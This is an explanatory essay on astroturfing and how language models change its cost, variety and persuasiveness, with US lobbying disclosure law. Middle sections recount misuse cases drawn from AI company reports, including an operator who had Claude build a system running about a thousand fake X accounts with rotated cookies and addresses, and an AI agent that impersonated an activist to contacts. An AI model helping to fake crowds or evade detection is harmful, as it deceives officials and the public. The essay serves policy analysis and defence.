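# Regulating AI-generated astroturfing: what earlier rules on paid protests, fake reviews and sockpuppets teach

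## What is astroturfing, and which parts of it can rules reach?

Astroturfing is the practice of presenting organised activity as the independent, spontaneous views of ordinary people. A company opposing a new tax might arrange for a legislator to receive thousands of letters, each apparently from a worried resident. A government might run hundreds of social media accounts in the names of citizens who admire it. Trade associations, political campaigns and online shops have done something similar with telegrams, hired crowds, product reviews or comments to government agencies. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such messages for almost nothing, each worded differently. But the practice and most of the rules that legislators, agencies and platforms have tried against it are much older than this software.

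The word plays on "grassroots" politics, which starts with ordinary people, and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, appears to have coined it. On 7 August 1985 the Washington Post quoted Bentsen's response to cards and letters from opponents of some insurance provisions. The senator said a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, and "this is generated mail." The word history *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* reprints that citation from an Oxford dictionary of political slang, along with a Bentsen remark from April 1986 about the liquor industry. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) tells the 1985 story with an alcohol tax in place of the insurance provisions, apparently combining the two stories. In the liquor case, the Distilled Spirits Council had placed newspaper advertisements against higher excise taxes,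 with coupons for readers to send in. Bentsen's office received 190 coupons, and the senders of a third of them had changed the text to support the tax. So at least some of this early AstroTurf mail came from real people with opinions of their own.

Astroturfing is older than its name. President Nixon had campaign staff send falsified telegrams of support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying*. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Cassius writes letters "in several hands", so that they seem to come from several citizens, and throws them in at Brutus's windows.

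Scholars have since broadened the term. Alloing and colleagues searched the academic literature up to 2022 and found 2,120 articles and conference papers with the term in their title, abstract or keywords, but only 41 were about astroturfing itself. Those 41 do not share a definition. Some cover only political campaigns, while others include fake reviews, click farms and trolling. They mostly share the idea of creating an illusion of more grassroots support than really exists. In a 2021 investigation, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, used a definition closer to a legal test. It covers passing off a campaign that someone has organised and paid for as a popular one, which gives "a false appearance of genuine, unpaid public support" (quoted in Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*). Payment is central to this definition, so it leaves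 out unpaid enthusiasts who each run many accounts.

### Four deceptions

An official who opens a letter from a resident will usually assume that the resident exists and chose to send it, that no interested party secretly paid for it, and that a thousand such letters come from a thousand people. Astroturfing makes at least one of these assumptions false, and the remedy depends on which one.

Some campaigns do not disclose their sponsor, the person or organisation that pays for the campaign and benefits from it. Alloing and colleagues discuss Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens who prefer glass bottles. Its supporters are real, but its website and Facebook page do not make clear that a public relations agency runs it for the glass-bottle industry.

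Other campaigns invent the speaker. Online, they usually do this with sockpuppets, accounts run by someone other than the person they pretend to be. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, studied accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that intervened in the 2016 US election. Some of the accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists, while others courted Trump supporters. Official consultations may now have the same problem. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, describes what researchers call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. The use of bots does not by itself show whether the names on such responses are invented or belong to real people.

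A falsely attributed comment, one submitted in a real person's name without their consent, does a different kind of harm because that person is a victim. On 19 June 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received a comment in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. It urged the agency to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* reproduces the story from the opening of James's report. Law & Crime reported James's finding that about 8.5 million comments in that proceeding used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge or consent.

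Astroturfing can also misrepresent how many people hold a view. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that the FCC received more than 22 million comments and that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million, in favour of keeping the rules. Invented speakers and borrowed names both inflate the number of supporters, but a person using a real name can also inflate it by sending the same objection fifty times to an agency that tallies messages.

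A campaign can involve one of these deceptions without the other. Alloing and colleagues sort cases by two questions: whether the organisation is open about its role, and whether the public it mobilises is authentic. The organisation behind Friends of Glass was not open about its role, but the public it mobilised was authentic. In their opposite case, tweets supposedly from Amazon employees backed the company's campaign against unionisation. Amazon was obviously the sponsor, but it was doubtful whether the employees were authentic. A duty to name the sponsor would have added nothing in the Amazon case, and a ban on fake accounts would not apply to Friends of Glass.

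The opinion in an astroturfed message need not be false or insincere. Many people sincerely wanted the net neutrality rules repealed, as many others wanted them kept, and fake comments were submitted for both sides. According to *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), astroturfing differs from disinformation because the deception is the inauthentic crowd and the sentiment need not be false, so methods built to find disinformation do not work against it. Alloing and colleagues say that a politician who publishes disinformation under their own name is not astroturfing, while a group that poses as an individual and posts a genuine message is.

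A rule against false content is therefore aimed at the wrong part of astroturfing. A fact-checker could find nothing to correct in a forged letter, because an opinion such as "The FCC should repeal this rule" is neither true nor false. But whether Kenneth Langsam wrote the letter, who paid for it and how many people agreed to send it are questions of fact. Rules can reach these parts of astroturfing, and a regulator can investigate them without taking a view on the policy. The sponsor is also paying for the appearance of many willing authors. Internal documents from the broadband industry's campaign, which James's office obtained, described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

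### A thousand letters

Suppose Harrow Drinks, an invented company, wants a town council to drop a planned deposit on plastic bottles. It pays a vendor, a firm that produces or delivers campaigns for hire, for 1,000 letters from residents. Every letter argues that the deposit will raise prices and burden small shops. The vendor can obtain the letters in several ways.

| How the vendor gets the letters | Hidden sponsor | Invented speaker | Real name without consent | Inflated number |
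|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members of a shopkeepers' association read a template that names Harrow as its source, agree with it and send it | No | No | No | No |
| The vendor pays 1,000 residents $10 each to sign; the letters mention neither Harrow nor the money | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| The vendor copies 1,000 names from a marketing list and leaves Harrow out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A language model writes letters from 1,000 residents who do not exist, with no mention of Harrow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

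The paid signers are a harder case, because a thousand people did sign and some of them may detest the deposit. But the council will assume that a thousand people cared enough to write without being paid, and the true number is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Alloing and colleagues count people who take money to participate as an inauthentic public. A law that required only that each signer exist and consent would allow all of them.

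Small changes can turn one kind of problem into another. If the template in the first version leaves out Harrow's name, the shopkeepers' letters have a hidden sponsor but are otherwise honest. If the vendor prints "paid for by Harrow Drinks" at the foot of the copied-name letters, the sponsor is disclosed, but the letters still attribute opinions to a thousand people who never expressed them. Harrow may itself have been deceived in that version, having paid for real signatures and received names copied from a mailing list.

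Only the last row mentions a language model, but one could have written the letters in all four. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to turn a complaint into a presentable letter, reads the draft and sends it, the council is right to take the letter as the view of one shopkeeper.

### Where ordinary advocacy ends

Hardly any movement is strictly spontaneous, because someone books the hall and writes the leaflet. In an article on a letter campaign by a group that Microsoft helped to finance, PRovoke Media noted that many companies and a good number of activist groups keep lists of supporters and print letters for them to sign. That practice was routine, but the Microsoft campaign became notorious because Utah's attorney general received letters from two dead people.

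*The astroturfing industry* (2015) reprints passages in which the sociologist Edward Walker describes a profession of consultants who use incentives and new technology to get citizens to take part. He describes them as selling methods that social movements and advocacy groups first developed. A consultant who finds real supporters and names the client deceives nobody, though one may still dislike the commerce.

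The Christian Science Monitor applies a stricter standard, under which it is astroturfing even for a Washington lobbyist to draft an angry letter that a compliant local places in the hometown paper. The local is a real person who has agreed to the letter, so readers lack only the lobbyist's role, which a line of disclosure would reveal. Another possible test is central direction. Schoch and colleagues argue that grassroots participants respond to their peers, each varying the message as they pass it on, whereas astroturfing agents follow instructions from the centre. This distinction helps researchers find suspicious accounts, but it would be too broad as a legal test because a trade union also sends central instructions to members who agree with them.

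A recent case from Tennessee is borderline. In July 2026 Ashley Smith received a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a nonprofit she had never heard of. The message asked her to speak up for the company Flock's licence-plate cameras and offered AI help with an email to officials. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reports that Smith noticed she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. The message contained little about its origins, which turned out to be a partnership between Flock and the nonprofit. Smith accused the company of manufacturing "fake neighbors".

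On the reported facts, that goes too far. Smith was a real resident who was free to send the email, and she chose to write an outraged one of her own instead. Offering draft letters only to supporters isn't deceptive either, since campaigns don't write letters for their opponents. The fault was that the email didn't name its sponsor. The nonprofit did describe Flock's role on its website, where it also said that it had designed and managed the campaign independently. But residents need that information when they decide whether to sign the email, and so do the officials who read it.

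### Who knows what

A campaign involves several parties, and none of them has all the facts that a rule would need. The sponsor pays a vendor, which may produce the text with general writing software or a language model from another company, the tool provider. The messages then travel through a channel, such as a social media platform or an agency's comment system, to an audience of officials, voters or customers.

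The net neutrality campaign shows how the parties in a chain of contractors know less about the work the further they are from it. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the campaign. The industry hired a lobbying firm, which, according to MediaPost, contracted with lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. The plan was to attract supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all the lead generators fabricated the responses instead. They copied names and addresses they already held, and one used records stolen in a data breach and posted online.

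James found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the organisers had ignored red flags and concealed the industry's involvement. When liability depends on such knowledge, a sponsor is safer not asking how its campaign is run. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, Arbel reported.

The ignorance can be real, though. Schoch and colleagues explain it as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting hired people to do what their employer wants. An organiser wants original messages from convincing personas but cannot tell how much effort the hired agents make without expensive monitoring, so the agents save effort by posting near-identical text.

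A tool provider sees the customer's account and instructions, but an order for 1,000 differently worded letters about a bottle deposit looks the same whether 1,000 shopkeepers are waiting to sign them or none. The channel's operator sees arrival times, addresses and repeated phrases, but usually nothing about money. The audience sees only the message. Even investigators cannot always find out who is behind a campaign. James's office never traced a group of more than 1.6 million comments in favour of net neutrality, many with postal addresses outside the United States. The consultant behind about 20,000 emails against a Californian air-quality rule did not answer when reporters asked who had paid, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

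Regulators and platforms have five main tools for acting on this chain. Sponsor disclosure requires whoever pays for a message or campaign to say so. Bans on false identity forbid speaking as a person who does not exist or has not agreed. Vendor and tool-provider liability holds the firms that gather the signatures, and possibly those whose software writes the text, responsible for fraud that the sponsor did not know about or avoided learning about. Through platform enforcement, social media companies remove groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are, which the companies call coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Identity checks test whether a message comes from a real, distinct and consenting person, but all 1,000 of Harrow's paid signers would pass.

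## What do language models change about cost, variety and persuasion?

A language model might help an astroturfing campaign by making its messages cheaper, more varied or more convincing. The evidence for each effect is different, though warnings about AI tend to treat them as one. The lower cost of text matters less than it first appears.

### Cost

Suppose Harrow Drinks, the invented bottle company, moves on from the town council to a national consultation and orders 20,000 letters, no two alike. Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. A 200-word letter is about 270 tokens, so the order is 5.4 million. The letters would cost $5.40 at $1 per million tokens, or $135 at $25 per million. People who spent five minutes on each letter would need nearly 1,700 hours, which would cost $25,000 at $15 an hour.

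That comparison overstates the saving, because hardly any campaign paid for 20,000 original letters. Campaigns wrote one letter and copied it, which cost almost nothing long before language models. A model saves money only if the campaign wants every letter to be different.

Text was rarely the main expense. In the net neutrality campaign, the broadband industry tried to buy willing supporters. A language model could have reworded the lead generators' comments, but it could not have supplied the people. Harrow has the same problem. Paying 1,000 residents $10 each to sign letters costs $10,000, while a model could write the letters for 27 cents. A vendor that skips the residents still needs names and addresses, which it must buy, already hold or steal, and it has to get thousands of messages past spam filters and web forms. On social media, it needs accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious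 uses of our models* (2026) similarly reports that the people behind the misuse it investigates typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

Researchers now track the market price of fake accounts. Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, assuming that a working phone number means a real person. Suppliers get round this check with "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards, and sell the codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, describes an index of what they charge. The researchers identified seventeen suppliers and kept the ten with the most traffic. They calculate the index from four of these at a time and keep the others in reserve. The accompanying article in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), reports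 that the index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The worldwide average for an account was $0.10 on X or Instagram, $0.12 on Amazon and $1.02 on WhatsApp. At the American price, 20,000 accounts would cost Harrow $5,200, nearly a thousand times as much as the text.

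That figure is only a rough guide. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the kind of SIM. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. A new account with no history or friends also looks suspicious, so operators spend time making it look used. But one account can post many comments, and a campaign that would need thousands of letters may need only hundreds of accounts.

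The price differences suggest that rules can make fake accounts more expensive. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements, and they think expensive SIMs probably discourage abuse. But an operator can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to comment on American politics, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show the account's phone number, so a foreign one stands out. This may explain why prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that demand from influence campaigns raised the prices, though the index cannot identify the buyers. If they are right, a country that makes its own phone numbers expensive protects political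 discussion on messaging apps much better than on Facebook.

Fake comments were already cheap before chatbots became popular. In a 2022 study co-written by Anton Dek, one of the researchers behind the index, having 200 fake comments placed on a typical post cost about ten euros, or five cents each.

Language models are starting to reduce some of the other costs because they can write software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, that used Anthropic's model Claude to build a system for running about a thousand fake X accounts. The system gave each account a "warm-up" period before deployment and regularly renewed its cookies and internet addresses. Software can now do this work, which once required staff, but a campaign still needs the phone numbers.

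### Variety

Copied text used to expose campaigns. As Schoch and colleagues explained, hired agents save effort by posting near-identical text, and anyone with a search tool can find two hundred accounts that share a sentence. A language model lets a campaign save effort without repeating itself. Harrow's vendor can ask a model for a letter from a retired nurse who worries about prices, then one from a student who works in a corner shop, and the two letters need not share a sentence.

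Campaigns already use language models to imitate many separate commenters. Anthropic found one operator in Kenya using Claude to produce political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Since the operator had already chosen the message, the model added volume and the appearance of 50 separate authors.

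When language models word each message differently, recipients can no longer spot a campaign by comparing texts for shared sentences. That comparison takes seconds, whereas finding out whether 50 differently worded messages have one author takes an investigation. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an asymmetry: attackers can easily change their content, while defenders must spend resources on verification and lose users' trust when they accuse the wrong person. Close reading is a poor substitute, since readers in the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues could identify posts from specially trained models only 54% of the time.

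Still, a thousand differently worded letters can resemble one another in less obvious ways. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) compared real comments from the Trump and Clinton forums on Reddit during the 2016 election with generated ones. The generated comments were hard to tell from real ones by reading. But when the researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning and style near each other, the real and generated comments formed clearly separate clusters. The simulation generated only the last comment in each thread, so it does not show whether the separation would persist in a longer exchange.

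Better evidence comes from the petition site Change.org, which added an AI writing tool in 2023. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how they changed in the two groups of countries. With the tool available, the median petition grew by about 54 words, from 110. The most common verbs in titles had been plain ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Petitions also became more alike, as the average similarity between two petitions, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by 0.056 from 0.240, or 23%.

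This result gives astroturfers little reason to worry, because everyone on Change.org was using the same model and hidden instructions, and a campaign can vary both. It is more troubling for investigators, because the petitioners were mostly ordinary people with their own causes. If thousands of honest petitioners sound alike because they used the same tool, a shared style is weak evidence of a common paymaster.

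### Persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Relative to a control group that had no such conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 percentage points, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

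The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. More information also came with more errors. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

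A typical astroturfed comment has no room for any of this. It may be ten words long, and readers don't discuss it with its author, whereas the conversations in the experiment lasted nine minutes on average. Harrow's letters are closer to another part of the experiment, in which participants read a single 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with the newer GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about seven points, which is a lot for one short text. But the participants were paid to take part and had only one message to read, while anyone reading Harrow's letters would have 20,000 to get through.

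A later experiment shows more clearly how much length matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. But the debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

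At the length of an ordinary comment, the model was no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it matched a coached champion, whom most campaigns can't hire. Even this restricted model had more than six exchanges with each person, which is more than a comment under a news story will get. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

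Language models may help a campaign more by getting people to act than by changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could persuade people in conversation to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Most of the effect was among people who already supported the cause. The fact-heavy approach that worked best for changing opinions was the least effective at getting signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 points.

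This resembles the text message to Ashley Smith in Tennessee, with which Neighbors for Strong Communities tried to find people who agreed and make it easy for them to act. If a model can turn quiet supporters into real signatories, a sponsor has less reason to invent signatories, and the only deception left may be about who paid. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their participants were paid to talk to the model for seven minutes, and that such attention may be hard to get elsewhere.

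Change.org petitions give some evidence of how AI-assisted writing performs when readers are not paid to read it. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to an AI tool to be better written and more persuasive on average. Yet Corpus and colleagues found no improvement in the share of petitions that reached ten signatures or received a comment within a month, and results were worse on some measures. Most petitions had trouble finding readers at all, which better writing did not fix, and about six in ten never reached ten signatures.

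Covert AI comments can at least enter a real debate. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, researchers ran 34 AI-driven accounts for four months without telling the other users. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to each person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics as inferred from their earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the rhetoric of those comments and the identities they adopted. The forum is an unusually favourable setting for such comments because its users have asked strangers to change their minds.

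All of this evidence concerns the argument in a message. Astroturfing relies at least as much on the number of people who seem to agree, and none of these experiments measured how readers respond to fifty apparently independent comments on the same side. Even a weak argument may be effective when that many people seem to support it.

### What exposed campaigns have achieved

Since at least 2024, companies that sell language models have published detailed accounts of campaigns that used such models. Many of these accounts rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for activity confined to one platform or community, to Category Six. The table draws on Anthropic's report and three from OpenAI: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from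 Russia* (2026).

| Campaign | Operator | Output | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High Five", Philippines (OpenAI) | Comm&Sense, a marketing company | Thousands of short comments, mostly for President Marcos or against the vice-president | Category Two |
| False local news sites on six continents (Anthropic) | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, plus more than 250 commenting accounts | Category Two |
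| Election platform, Malaysia (Anthropic) | BBS Bilisim, which sold access to it | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Category Two |
| Electricity prices and party politics, Kenya (Anthropic) | One operator, who also promoted shops | Tweets in batches of 50 | Category One |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", United States (OpenAI) | Probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments | Comments and images blaming data centres for electricity bills | Category One |
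| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Operators in Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Low Category Three |

Several of these operators were ordinary businesses, and such campaigns now look like another service marketing agencies can offer alongside their regular work. Comm&Sense used ChatGPT to choose themes for replies, write comments of up to ten words, and then write sales pitches about the campaign. LKM's sites took different political sides in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were, and noted that hiring a firm lets a sponsor deny involvement.

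The generated comments often drew little engagement. OpenAI found no High Five comment with more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The firm behind High Five wanted to flood the comment sections of Facebook news posts, but on one post it contributed only several hundred of some 23,000 comments. In a separate operation, probably Chinese, OpenAI counted 220 generated comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199, so most of the video's apparent audience was the campaign itself.

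The campaigns that reached people usually had a channel of their own. The Russian operators behind the Burke Institute also had Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which used Claude to help write radio scripts, reached Category Four because a local station broadcast its material to listeners every day.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports that information campaigns have used Google's models for research, writing and translation, but that none of these attempts produced breakthrough capabilities. WEKU (2025), an American public radio station, reported a similar judgement from Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, who said that using AI did not generally bring more engagement to the operations in the June 2025 report.

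Some researchers are more worried, including Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the work on the price index and warns that "bot armies are getting more persuasive and harder to spot." The University of Cambridge points to a network of 1,140 X accounts that used AI to hold automated conversations. The concern is agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic found an operation, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, whose members shared an AI agent with a long-term memory of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. They had it read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate that person and talk to the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know.

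The best reason not to dismiss the warnings is that agents make conversations cheap too. The experiments found large effects in conversations, while most of the exposed campaigns posted comments, which mostly don't work. A campaign could now try conversations instead. It would still have to find people willing to talk politics with a stranger for ten minutes, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible on a large scale. But the activist's contacts talked because they thought they knew who was writing.

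The low reach figures also come from campaigns that got caught, so they can't establish how well undetected campaigns do. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and stopped several before they could build an audience. A company can see misuse only on its own models, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy favours Chinese models that operators run on their own machines, where no American company would see any misuse. The companies also have an interest in reporting that they catch abuse and that it achieves little, and OpenAI's account of the data-centre campaign concerns criticism of its own industry. None of this makes the findings wrong.

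Likes and shares are the wrong measure for some astroturfing. The roughly 20,000 emails against the Californian air-quality rule were meant for a handful of officials and did not need to be shared. The same is true of the testimony that, according to Anthropic, an operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Harrow's 20,000 letters would score very low on the Breakout Scale because the public would never see them, but the agency would still receive 20,000 objections.

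## Who has had to reveal that they paid for a campaign or a crowd?

An agency that receives Harrow's 20,000 objections cannot tell who paid for them. A law could require Harrow to disclose that it did, and lobbying laws already impose a similar duty on people who approach officials directly. But US federal law largely doesn't cover money spent on getting the public to approach officials, and in 2007 the Senate rejected a proposal to change that. Some states, cities and other countries cover more of this spending. California bans faked public support altogether, but the ban has led to one fine in more than fifty years.

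### What federal lobbying law leaves out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires professional lobbyists to register with Congress and report quarterly on their work for each client. A "lobbying contact" under the Act is a communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official on a client's behalf. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid person counts as a client's lobbyist after making more than one such contact, if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work time for that client over any three months. A lobbying firm need not register a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

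Persuading members of the public to write to Congress does not count as a lobbying contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* explained in 2008 that an organisation that does nothing else does not have to register, however much it spends, and neither does a firm it hires to do this. Suppose Harrow wants Congress to abandon a national bottle deposit. If it pays a lobbying firm $4,000 a quarter to visit Senate offices regularly, the firm must register and name Harrow. If Harrow hires no lobbyist and instead pays a vendor $500,000 to get 20,000 people to write in, nobody has to report anything.

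Companies that already have registered lobbyists sometimes report what they spend on grassroots campaigns. They can choose between methods of counting their lobbying spending. Method C includes grassroots lobbying on legislation and Method A does not, according to slides from the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for corporate lobbyists and communications staff. Two companies that run identical letter campaigns can therefore report different totals. Method C also includes state lobbying, so readers cannot tell from the total how much a company spent on letters.

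Under the Act, a front group that lobbies officials directly must name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps to plan or supervise the lobbying. But an organisation that only donates or pays dues does not count as active, so a sponsor can avoid being named by leaving the decisions to others.

Disclosure can also come too late. Reports are due twenty days after the end of each quarter, so a company that runs a campaign in early January need not report it until 20 April, by which time Congress may have voted. The letters also need not mention the sponsor.

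Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) put federal lobbying revenue at more than $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term. That figure leaves out most paid grassroots mobilisation, as well as social media influencers and public relations work. Lobbyists described all three as a growing part of major campaigns.

### The 2007 vote

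In January 2007 the Senate debated an ethics bill that would have closed part of this gap. Section 220 would have required lobbyists to disclose what they received or spent on "paid efforts to stimulate grassroots lobbying". Firms that took $25,000 or more in a quarter for such work would have had to register, even if they never spoke to an official.

Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan who helped write the section, argued that lobbyists were reporting their meetings but leaving out phone banks and organised letter-writing. He cited an old Wall Street Journal estimate that such campaigns had cost $790 million over two years. Lobbyists would have had to give only estimates, rounded to the nearest $20,000, and the section exempted messages to an organisation's own members and campaigns aimed at fewer than 500 people. Supporters also saw the proposal as a matter of fairness, since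 charities already reported their grassroots lobbying to the tax authorities and businesses did not, as the Center for Effective Government noted.

Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, moved to delete the section. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2007), he warned that someone who spent some money getting the neighbours to write to Congress would become a paid lobbyist and risk a $200,000 fine for not registering. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Right to Life Committee, which rarely agree, both opposed the section. John McCain, who generally supported tighter lobbying rules, feared that small citizens' groups would face quarterly paperwork and possible criminal penalties.

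Bennett's example was misleading. Joseph Lieberman, who had also helped write the section, replied that a group would have to report only if it hired a professional lobbyist and paid them more than $25,000 a quarter. The Congressional Research Service later read the proposal in much the same way, saying that a group that used its own employees, members or volunteers to mobilise the public on its own behalf would not have had to register for that. The ACLU had a better objection, which was that the loose definition of a "grassroots lobbying firm" might include a single person whom the ACLU paid to mobilise the public. Better drafting could have fixed this, but with a fine of $200,000, a cautious lawyer might well have told a small group to keep quiet.

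Bennett also argued that Congress did not need the protection because its staff could recognise a phoney campaign in "about 3 nanoseconds" from the identical letters. In one office where Bennett had worked, staff put such mail in a separate sack and threw it away unread, including any from sincere constituents who had used the template. The argument was reasonable in 2007, but it no longer holds because a language model can now word every letter differently.

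On 18 January the Senate voted 55–43 to delete the section, according to the Congressional Record. All 48 Republicans present and seven Democrats voted to delete it. The ethics bill became law that September without requiring disclosure of grassroots lobbying. Nearly two decades later, Bloomberg Law found little interest in Congress in revising the rules.

Under Section 220, the FCC and the public might have learned that the broadband industry was paying for comments in the net neutrality campaign. But the section would not have stopped the fraud, because a lobbyist could have reported the industry's spending accurately without knowing that the lead generators had copied the names.

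### Wider duties in states, cities and other countries

Many American states have adopted the kind of disclosure rule for grassroots lobbying that the Senate rejected. In *Mowing Down the Grassroots*, Milyo (2010) counted 36 states whose lobbying laws covered grassroots lobbying, 22 of them explicitly. Milyo opposed these laws, and the count is now old. Courts have mostly upheld these laws where they only require paid campaigners to disclose.

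Washington State has had such a law since the 1970s. Anyone who spends more than a set amount on a public campaign meant mainly to influence state legislation must register as its sponsor, whether or not they employ a lobbyist. They must also name the firms they hired and their larger contributors. If Harrow spent more than that amount on its letter campaign against a bill in the state legislature, it would have to register even if it never contacted a legislator.

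Some cities have set much lower thresholds than the Senate considered. Baltimore requires a group to register once it has spent more than $1,000 on grassroots activity, according to the law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns*. Denver's 2026 ordinance sets the threshold at $5,000 a year, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (2026). Bennett's worry about neighbours applies more to these laws, because a residents' group could spend $1,000 on leaflets and a hall. A higher threshold would still catch most commercial campaigns. But if Harrow already has a mailing list and needs only text, it could use a language model to run a large email campaign for less than even Baltimore's limit.

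Canada covers public appeals in its ordinary lobbying register. The federal Lobbying Act requires lobbyists who register to list their techniques, including "grass-roots communication", which means asking the public to put pressure on officials. Readers of the register can see that a company's lobbyist was organising letters, but they can't tell which letters those were.

The United States does require disclosure of public campaigns when the client is foreign. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political or publicity work in the country for a foreign government, party or other foreign principal. Its definition of political activity includes trying to influence any section of the American public, so the law can cover an agent who never meets an official. Agents must register, file details of their contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute.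 A public relations firm that secretly organised "concerned citizens" for a foreign ministry could be committing a crime, but it might not have to file anything with the federal government if it did the same work for Harrow.

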